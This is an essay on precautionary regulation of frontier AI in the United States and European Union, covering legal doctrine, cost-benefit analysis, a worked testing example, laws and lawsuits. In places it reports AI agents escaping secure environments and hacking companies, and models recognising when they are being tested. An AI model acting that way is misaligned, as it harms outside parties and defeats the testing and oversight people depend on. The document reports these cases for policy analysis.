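# Precautionary measures for advanced AI in the United States and the European Union

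## What precaution means in law and how to tell whether it is being taken

Precautionary measures for advanced AI are the laws, tests and emergency powers that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI models before anyone has proved that the harm will happen. The idea behind them is the precautionary principle, which took shape in German policy in the early 1970s and entered the treaties of the European Union in the 1990s. Europeans and Americans have argued about it ever since, mostly over food, chemicals and the climate.

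A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas a specialised system does one job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the risks, with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Three of those risks dominate the debate over precaution. Attackers can use a model to find flaws in software and write malicious code, which makes large-scale cyberattacks easier. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens or toxins might help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon. And AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the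 systems of that time were not capable enough to cause such a loss of control. By August 2026, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) were reporting in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that AI agents (models that act with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

Policymakers who face these risks are in what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting early may entrench rules that do no good, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Testing is of limited help because models now often distinguish a test from real use, and results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Lawyers and regulators faced the same dilemma with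 other products decades ago and developed the precautionary principle in response.

### Three versions of the principle

The precautionary principle has no agreed wording. A 1999 catalogue lists 19 interpretations, which Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, reduce to three main ones. The mildest, used in the 1990 Bergen Declaration on the environment, is that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. It permits a government to regulate but does not specify what the government should do. Wiener and Rogers think it rebuts a bad argument for delay, since full certainty never arrives, but leaves that central question unanswered.

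A more aggressive version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty justifies action. Where an activity threatens health or the environment, authorities should take measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. Wiener and Rogers take this wording from the Wingspread Statement of 1998, but they argue that if the cause of a harm is unclear, so is the measure that would prevent it.

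In the most aggressive version of precaution, uncertainty shifts the burden of proof to whoever creates the risk. The activity stays forbidden until its proponent shows that it poses no risk, or an acceptable one. One advantage is that the company that makes a product can usually find out about its dangers more cheaply than anyone else. The effect of the rule depends largely on how strict the standard of proof is. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, argues that a standard of "no harm" would amount to a ban because no activity could meet it, including medicine and precautionary regulation, which has side effects of its own.

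In 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. Under the mildest version of precaution, a government may act on such a finding but does not have to. If uncertainty justifies action, someone ought to take a measure, and the developers' safeguards might be enough. If uncertainty shifts the burden of proof, being unable to rule out the risk is not good enough, and the developer cannot release the model until it has a better answer.

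All three versions trade false negatives, which are findings of safety that later turn out wrong, against false positives, which are findings of danger that later turn out wrong. False negatives lead to damage, while false positives cost money, restrict freedom and deprive people of a technology's benefits. Precautions can also create new dangers while reducing old ones. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who has pressed that objection hardest, makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the exception to AI. The burden-shifting version is a minority reading. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts do not think the principle calls for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof.

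### The European conditions

The EU treaties prescribe the precautionary principle only once, for the environment, and do not define it. Judges and officials have since widened it. In 1998 the Court of Justice ruled on a ban on British beef exports, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had imposed to stop the spread of BSE ("mad cow disease"). The court held that where a risk to health is uncertain, the institutions may protect people without waiting until the reality and seriousness of the risk become fully apparent. The Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives detailed guidance on when and how to use the principle, but does not change the law. It covers the environment and human, animal and plant health, so it clearly applies to an engineered pathogen but less clearly to a cyberattack on a bank.

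The European Commission wants three conditions met before anyone invokes the precautionary principle: someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect, the scientific evaluation is as complete as possible, and too much uncertainty remains to determine the risk. The views of a minority of scientists can count if those scientists are credible. Officials then make a political decision about how much risk is acceptable. They may ban a product, but they may also fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

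If authorities do act, six conditions apply. Proportionality means that the measure should fit the level of protection that society has chosen. The Commission rejects zero risk as a goal and wants officials to consider milder measures that protect equally well, though it accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Officials should also consider harm that may surface only after ten or twenty years. Non-discrimination means treating comparable cases alike wherever the product comes from. A rule that bound an American developer but spared a French one with an equally capable model would fail this condition. Consistency means that the measure should be similar in scope and nature to those already taken in equivalent fields where the science is complete.

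The examination of costs and benefits compares action with inaction, in the short and long term, and covers public acceptability as well as money. The Commission deliberately gives the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the 2002 *Artegodan* ruling, in which the EU's General Court read the principle as obliging authorities to put public health, safety and the environment first. The measure is provisional and subject to review. It lasts while the science is inconclusive and the risk is too high, and it should be changed or ended in response to new findings.

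The sixth condition concerns who has to produce the evidence. EU law treats drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the business that wants to sell them has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For most other products, a user, a consumer association or a public authority may have to demonstrate the danger. The European Commission lets officials shift that burden to the producer case by case but refuses to make this a general rule.

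Official European doctrine is therefore milder than its reputation. As Wiener and Rogers observe, it starts from the principle that uncertainty does not excuse inaction and then adds qualifications. It shifts the burden of proof only for selected products, and whether to treat a frontier model like a medicine or like a household appliance is the kind of choice the Commission left to politics.

### The American reliance on cost-benefit analysis

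The United States has never adopted the precautionary principle as a general basis for regulation. Its federal agencies usually rely on cost-benefit analysis. They estimate the harm a rule would prevent, put a value on it where they can, and compare it with the rule's cost. In 1981, Ronald Reagan told agencies in Executive Order 12291 to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi 2026, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*). Since 1993, Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required them to assess the costs and benefits of major rules (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The Supreme Court likewise held in 1980, in a case about benzene, a workplace chemical, that the federal workplace safety agency must demonstrate a "significant risk" before it regulates, and that conjecture about an uncertain risk is not enough.

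American and European approaches to precaution are closer than they may seem. Wiener and Rogers found the Commission's guide and Executive Order 12866 similar in many ways, since both call for scientific grounds and for measures that maximise net benefits. Wiener adds that American law has often been precautionary without using the name. In the 1970s federal courts endorsed precautionary regulation of air pollution and of threats to endangered species. The safety review of new drugs before sale is older still, and it fully applies the burden-shifting version of the principle.

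Cost-benefit analysis works best with a probability, or a defensible range of probabilities, but there is no long record from which to estimate one for a harm from advanced AI such as loss of control. An agency can leave the harm out of the calculation, which favours waiting, or choose a number and risk a lawsuit over it.

American practice has also moved away from benefit-cost analysis. In Donald Trump's first term, Executive Order 13771 gave each agency a budget for the costs of its rules and made it eliminate two rules for every new one. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) points out that neither requirement took account of benefits. Joe Biden repealed the order on his first day in office. An order from the White House (2025) revived the approach, this time with ten rules to be eliminated for every new one, but it also restored the 2003 guidance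 on how to analyse costs and benefits, so the method formally remains in place. Fraas and colleagues describe the repeals that the administration has directed since January 2025, without regard to costs and benefits, as a major departure from the Reagan tradition. A budget that counts only costs puts any agency rule on AI safety at a disadvantage, because it includes what developers spend on compliance but not the harm from an attack that the rule might prevent.

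### Which side has been more cautious

Many people believe that Europe regulates on suspicion of harm while the United States waits for proof. Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, described the difference in similar terms in 1999. The political scientist David Vogel argued that the United States was stricter until about 1990 and Europe was stricter afterwards.

Famous cases can support almost any view of whether the United States or Europe is more precautionary. The US Food and Drug Administration approved rBST, an artificial hormone that raises milk yields, in 1993. Europe banned it, although Wiener and Rogers report that the available science did not support fears that it harmed human health. The United States was stricter than Europe about mad cow disease in donated blood. The EU is more cautious about genetically modified crops, while the United States has been more cautious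 about new drugs and fine particles in the air.

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) sampled risks to avoid relying on famous cases. They collected 403 published lists of risks from 252 sources, with nearly 12,000 entries in all. After excluding other regions of the world and merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks, from crime and car accidents to pesticides and war, and drew 100 of them at random.

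Two researchers separately judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if Europe was stricter, -1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. The side that regulated first therefore counted as stricter every year until the other caught up. The researchers also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3, weighted the scores by these ratings, and settled disagreements by discussion.

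The average across all risks and years was 0.04 with the weighting and -0.02 without it, on a scale from -1 to +1. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The individual histories varied widely.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both sides equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
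| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other complex pattern | 12 |

Europe became somewhat more precautionary relative to the United States after about 1990, but its lead in 2004 was still less than 0.1 on that scale. The full reversal Vogel described, from a stricter United States to a stricter Europe, occurred in five of 100 risks. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) cites that figure in reply to a later book by Vogel and attributes the disagreement mainly to how each side chose its cases. It also warns against mistaking European rhetoric about precaution for European policy.

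These results undermine the presumption that a rule must be the more cautious one because it is European, but they do not show which side will be stricter about AI. The data stop in 2004, long before frontier models existed. Twelve of the 33 ties are risks for which Hammitt and colleagues found no information about regulation. They scored rules as enacted and did not look at compliance. They also weighted every risk equally, so a government that was strict about grave dangers and relaxed about trivial ones would have looked average.

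### A worked example: testing before release

A small example shows what a precaution is worth when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous. It is invented, and the numbers could stand for any unit of value. Releasing a new model now brings a gain of 100. With even odds the model is either safe or carries a 10% chance of an irreversible loss of 5,000. A test that costs 10 reveals which kind of model it is. The developer has three options:

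- Release at once: 100 − (0.5 × 0.10 × 5,000) = −150
- Never release: 0
- Test first, and release only if the model is safe: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) − 10 = +40

Here, a ban is better than releasing the model untested, and testing it first is better than a ban. The test is valuable only because its result might change the decision. A developer who would release the model regardless of the result would lose 10 by testing and end up at −160.

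Testing first is the best choice over a wide range of odds, not just even ones. Let *p* be the probability that the model is the dangerous kind. Releasing at once is then worth 100 − 500*p*, and testing first is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10, or 90 − 100*p*. Testing is better than immediate release when *p* is above 2.5%, and better than never releasing when *p* is below 90%. A regulator with only a very rough idea of the probability could still be confident that the test was worth doing, which makes the missing numbers in cost-benefit analysis somewhat less of a problem.

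The value of testing first depends heavily on the quality of the test. Suppose the test passes a fraction *m* of dangerous models as safe. Each such mistake leads to a release worth 100 − 500 = −400, so the value of testing first falls to 40 − 200*m*, which is zero if the test misses one dangerous model in five. This is why it is so troubling that models can recognise a test, as Bengio and colleagues report.

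The case for waiting also depends partly on the loss being irreversible. If the developer could undo the loss, it might reasonably release the model, monitor it and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. It cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. The calculation also leaves out other developers. A rival ready to release a similar model during the delay could reduce both the gain from waiting and the protection it provides.

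### Five tests for a safeguard

Whether a government is taking precaution is hard to judge from the titles of its laws. Five questions make the judgement easier.

| Test | Question | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Does the safeguard act before harm? | Tests before release | Damages after an attack |
| Burden of proof | Must the developer show safety? | Approval of the kind that drugs need | A regulator that must prove danger first |
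| Power to stop | Can someone halt the model? | An order that blocks release | A duty to publish a report |
| Reach | Does it cover the stage where danger arises? | Duties that include a developer's internal use | Duties that begin at release |
| Verification | Can outsiders check compliance? | Inspectors with access to the model | The developer's own word |

Timing and the burden of proof come from the older debate. For Wiener and Rogers, a rule is more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source of harm. The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The power to stop follows from the worked example, where a test that could not hold the model back was worse than no test. Using the European principle to stop a product is also established practice. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary,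 gives halting distribution and ordering a product off the market as examples.

A rule's reach needs more thought for AI than for most products. A drug still in the laboratory threatens few people, but the AI agents that broke into companies in 2026 were working inside their developers' own environments. Verification addresses the weakness in the transatlantic scores, where a strict rule scores well even if nobody obeys it.

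A safeguard can pass some of these tests and fail others. A law that makes a developer publish its safety plan before release does well on timing, but it fails the test of power to stop if no one has the authority to act on a bad plan. Passing the tests shows that a safeguard is precautionary, but whether it is worth having depends on its proportionality and costs. A permanent ban on new models would act early and stop everything, yet in the worked example it would be worth 40 less than testing.

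### The main instruments

European Union:

- August 2024: the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, enters into force.
- July 2025: the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models.
- August 2025: the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- August 2026: the Commission, through its AI Office, gains the power to enforce those duties.

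United States:

- June 2025: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with developers.
- September 2025: SB 53, a California law on published safety frameworks and the reporting of serious incidents.
- December 2025: the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety duties of large frontier developers.
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release.
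- June 2026: a federal directive to Anthropic to restrict access to two models over their cyber capabilities, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, recount.
- August 2026: a White House framework for evaluating frontier AI, which Hiscott and colleagues report the government announced without publishing.

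## The view that both governments are failing to take precaution

None of the main American or European instruments requires a developer to convince a regulator that a model is safe before training or releasing it. Many campaigners, and some scientists and state officials, think omitting this requirement is negligent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told members of the European Parliament that the race to build superintelligent systems might go down as "the biggest moral failure of government that ever occurred", according to the campaign group PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

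The argument has five steps:

1. The developers themselves say that their systems could cause a catastrophe.
2. Some of that harm would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the mistake and correct it.
3. The developer holds most of the evidence about what its model can do.
4. A company that creates such a risk should therefore have to show that its product is safe before going further, as the makers of medicines and aircraft do.
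5. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires this of AI developers.

The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits gathered much of the material for the first step of this argument in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026). They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper, according to which AI that matches people at most mental tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030 and do harm that might "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

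*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that losing control of advanced AI might be irreversible. Climate change moves slowly enough to allow some trial and error, but people might get only one chance to keep control of a system more intelligent than they are.

The third step is weak because even a developer that holds most of the available evidence about its model may not have much. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked an outside platform in July 2026, OpenAI took days to find out, according to the plaintiffs. They argue that such limited knowledge supports their case, because a company that does not understand its own system cannot protect the public from it.

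### A duty under international law

Most people who hold this view say that governments ought to regulate AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three legal scholars in Hong Kong, argues that international law already obliges them to. It starts from the premise that AI could cause human extinction. Scientists generally accept that the probability is above zero, though they disagree on the figure and most of those who warn of the risk do not call it high.

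The article then argues that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment to any threat to humanity's existence. It combines this principle with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to refrain from killing people, to protect them from threats, and to control private companies where necessary. Read together, the two would oblige a state to act against a grave threat to life before science has confirmed it, and the benefits of AI would not justify delay.

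The article argues for legal measures because developers and countries are unlikely to restrain themselves. It describes them as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better by holding back together but each gains by pressing on. It argues that existing rules are inadequate because the AI Act does not directly address extinction, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and California's governor vetoed a frontier safety bill in 2024. This account is now slightly out of date, since California has SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice covers loss of control.

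The article states the precautionary principle in something close to its mildest version, under which a government cannot use scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. This creates a duty to regulate but does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. The government could meet its duty by making developers prove safety, but perhaps also by imposing mandatory tests or inspections. The duty would require developers to prove safety only if nothing weaker would protect life, which depends on how good the tests and inspections are.

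The legal foundation is also contestable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and human rights institutions have yet to consider AI as a threat to human existence. The United States ratified the main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1992, but declared that its provisions would not take effect in American courts without further legislation. According to the article, such an obligation would work largely through moral legitimacy and damage to a state's reputation, which are weak constraints, at least in Washington.

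### Enforcement or a halt

In Europe, several people who hold this view mainly want officials to use existing law. In November 2026, the policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by Russell and two members of the European Parliament, wrote an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, summarises the demands.

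The signatories think systemic risk rose sharply during 2026, as Anthropic's Mythos and other new models became capable of dangerous cyberattacks. They want full enforcement of the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The European Commission had already sent developers requests for information, and the signatories ask it to be ready to follow these with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report, for example about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations. Finally, they ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed.

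The demand for verification addresses a real weakness. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. CeSIA is also dissatisfied with voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms when they signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November, but CeSIA objected that the document has no means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

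American campaigners have no comparable federal statute to enforce, and the US president has called existential risk from AI a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Some have gone to court. In the November suit, they ask a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

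The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
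- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits also argue that the companies create a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers public health or interferes with the use of property, in this case including computer systems. The California statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which probably explains why the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. No court had ruled by mid-November.

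The suit seeks a very precautionary result, but under ordinary procedure the plaintiffs have to prove their case. A judge who found the evidence evenly balanced would therefore have to let development continue. This is presumably one reason the complaint relies so heavily on statements by the defendants' own leaders.

Two other cases come closer to shifting the burden. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a motion by Florida to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded to Florida that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That objection is fair when a case targets a single developer, but it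 is weaker against the nonprofits' suit, which names five.

Supporting enforcement is different from supporting a halt, though one person can do both. Russell also signed an open letter in October 2025 that sought to prohibit superintelligence until it is "reliably safe and controllable" and has public support, SpaceDaily reported. The Commission could meet most of the November letter's demands with powers it already has. The main demands are for outsiders who can check what developers report, not for a reversed burden of proof. Enforcement would not satisfy the nonprofits, because they want frontier development to stop and the AI Act regulates it.

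### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

The nonprofits claim that no other industry may regulate itself when it develops such dangerous products. Taken literally, that is an overstatement, even for dangerous products. In both jurisdictions, most goods can be sold without anyone's approval. Medicines and aircraft are exceptions that legislators made after deciding that the ordinary rule was too risky. The nonprofits therefore have to show that frontier models are also too risky for the ordinary rule.

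| | New medicine | New airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator judges | One substance for stated uses | One design within stated limits | Would have to judge a system with no fixed use |
| Main evidence of safety | Trials on patients | Analysis of how parts fail, plus tests | Tests for dangerous abilities and of safeguards |
| First official permission | Before the first human trial | Before the first test flight | None required |

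Advanced AI resembles drugs and aircraft in that users cannot judge the danger for themselves, the manufacturer knows the product best, and a mistake can kill. A drug company needs permission before the first volunteer takes a dose, long before any sale, so a rule that applied to AI models during development would have a precedent.

The comparison between AI models and medicines is weakest on intended use. Regulators approve a medicine for a particular condition, and trials measure whether it helps patients with that condition. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test. The same model drafts contracts and finds flaws in software, and a customer can connect it to new tools the day after a test.

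Defenders of approval can reasonably answer that the regulator could leave most uses alone and examine a short list of grave dangers, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control. Drug approval does not cover every use either, since doctors often prescribe approved drugs for conditions that the original trials did not study. Aviation regulators already deal with changing products by requiring manufacturers to get new approval for major modifications.

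The comparison with drug regulation has two implications that its proponents may not welcome. First, drug regulators approve drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are greater, so an AI regulator on the same model would have to weigh benefits too. Second, approval is only as reliable as the checks behind it. American regulators delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

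### What would count as proof of safety

Suppose a developer did have to prove safety. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If 3,000 patients take a drug without a serious reaction, the rate of such reactions is probably below one in 1,000, which is good enough for many illnesses.

A developer could run three million test tasks without an escape and conclude that the model's escape rate is below one in a million. That would not be good enough for a widely used model, because if customers gave it a billion tasks a day, that rate would still allow a thousand escapes a day. The conclusion also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when models can often recognise a test.

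Aircraft engineers also have a safety target they can't confirm by testing. It is usually about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and confirming it would take three billion hours of flying. Instead they calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and the backups for each one. They can do this because they understand how the parts work, but nobody yet understands the inside of a frontier model that well. The International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* calls safe AI "an unsolved scientific problem".

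If no developer can prove that its AI is safe, a duty to prove safety would for now amount to a ban. Wiener raised this objection to a standard of "no harm". Those who want a halt can accept that result, because they see developers' inability to meet the standard as the best reason for having it.

A regulator could ask for less by requiring the developer to prove how often its test misses dangerous models, instead of proving that its model is safe. In the previous section's example, where safe and dangerous models were equally likely, testing was better than a ban only if the test missed fewer than one dangerous model in five. A developer can measure this rate, at least roughly, by building dangerous behaviour into some models and asking testers who don't know which ones to find them. The result would reveal little about dangers that nobody had thought to build in, but it would be evidence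 that an outsider could check.

Neither the eight states' demand for models "aligned with human values" nor the 2025 letter's standard of "reliably safe and controllable" includes a way to measure success. This is a serious gap in the view, because without such a measure, a judge or an official would be deciding how much risk is acceptable while calling it a question of proof.

### Whether the companies' warnings are evidence

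Executives have reasons to warn of catastrophe that have little to do with its likelihood. Saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound worth investing in. The Decoder reports that some people in the field consider the warnings exaggerated or even strategic, and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about the kind of systems Anthropic builds. LeCun worked for a competitor and thought language models were heading for a dead end.

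The statements in the complaint vary in quality. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. That sounds like a joke, and it predates every frontier model. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate, and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes less severe than extinction. Anthropic's statement to investors deserves more weight because companies are liable for misleading investors, but lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in such documents. The statement also describes the size of a possible loss but not its probability.

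Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. reply, with some justification, that independent experts support what the companies say. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, signed the 2025 letter along with Russell, and none of them runs a frontier developer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The letter and the survey record opinions, but the break-ins of 2026 showed that agents can leave a test environment and do damage, though an agent that hacks a company is still far from one that nobody can ever stop.

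OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published a letter about a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses them of fighting safeguards at the same time. Hypocrisy would not make the warning true or false, but a company that has publicly described a danger will find it awkward to tell a regulator that it is imaginary.

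The warnings are therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence that the people closest to the technology cannot rule one out. That may be enough to justify a precautionary measure. The European Commission's guidance lets officials act on the views of a credible minority of scientists. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission and the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. A testing requirement would not settle who bears the burden when the results are inconclusive.

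## The view that moving fast is the safer course

Requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe protects people only if waiting is less dangerous than going ahead. Opponents of precaution doubt that it is, because they think delay also harms people and a country that holds back may face a worse danger from one that doesn't. The White House takes roughly this position, as do several writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. Cass Sunstein laid the philosophical groundwork before the AI debate began.

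### Risks on every side

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the mildest version of the principle, which he regards as a truism, and finds most of the European Commission's guidance sensible. He objects to the strong version, which demands strict regulation of any possible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. Critics usually object instead that the strong version would be ruinously expensive.

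Regulation can create risk by taking away a benefit. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from people who need them. Regulation can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a costly limit on arsenic in tap water may lead households to use private wells that contain more arsenic.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. AI seems likely to provoke the same reaction. An AI agent that hacks a company makes the news, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a model had helped discover a drug a year earlier.

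This objection leaves no presumption in favour of either caution or speed, because a developer who releases a model early is also choosing one set of risks over another.

Sunstein does accept a narrower rule. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic, partly because politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators who lack information buy an "option" to prevent irreversible harm later. Testing first in the worked example was such an option, and it cost 10.

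Campaigners who apply the catastrophe rule to AI go further than its author. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when nobody can assign probabilities, the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes, and the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. AI may well meet the first two conditions, but Sunstein doubts that it meets the third, because eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

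He would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would give up to avoid it. They would give up a great deal under a permanent ban on frontier models and much less under a month of testing, so his doubts about maximin are a far stronger objection to a ban than to testing.

### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies the harm of delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Some 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

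In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

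These figures count only people alive today, so they give no weight to the loss of all future generations. They also come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting months or a few years is the best choice in many of his models. In many cases he advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. He also thinks a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

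Bostrom's death toll also gives a rough estimate of the lives lost by delaying a model for a short test. At 170,000 deaths a day, a 30-day delay would cause 5.1 million deaths, on the extreme assumption that the model would have prevented all deaths from its first day. With about 8 billion people alive and every life counted equally, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

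Others make a more modest case. CEPA, another Washington think tank, warns that premature legislation could lead to deaths, because AI might improve human decisions that are far from perfect. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promises new drugs, materials and ways to harness energy, and calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Yet the plan also says that slow adoption by large organisations holds back AI's benefits more than any shortage of models does. If that is right, delaying the newest model by a few weeks would do the economy little harm, and less than rules that made hospitals or banks slower to use existing models.

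### Rules that fix a mistaken guess

Early motoring laws required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each car. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) calls this the classic case of a precaution based on the wrong danger. Legislators knew the danger of runaway horses, so they held cars to walking pace, although a trained driver had more control over a car than a coachman had over his horses. The rule cancelled the car's main advantage. It also gave pedestrians a false sense of security and no reason to learn how to behave around faster traffic.

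The legislators were right that fast cars are dangerous, and road accidents now kill more than a million people a year worldwide. But they chose a poor remedy. Britain dropped the walking escort in 1896, and a bad rule does lasting damage only if it is hard to repeal.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that regulation creates path dependency, meaning that early choices narrow later ones, and that premature rules could bring about the outcomes people fear. Ball would wait for a problem to take shape before regulating it. He opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, but supports its successor, SB 53, so his position allows for some early rules.

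In the AEI report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) makes the more basic objection that risk management assumes regulators know what might go wrong. Nobody, she argues, can list in advance the harms of a system that adapts to endless uses. She concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and she prefers rules for specific uses, with insurance to deal with the consequences.

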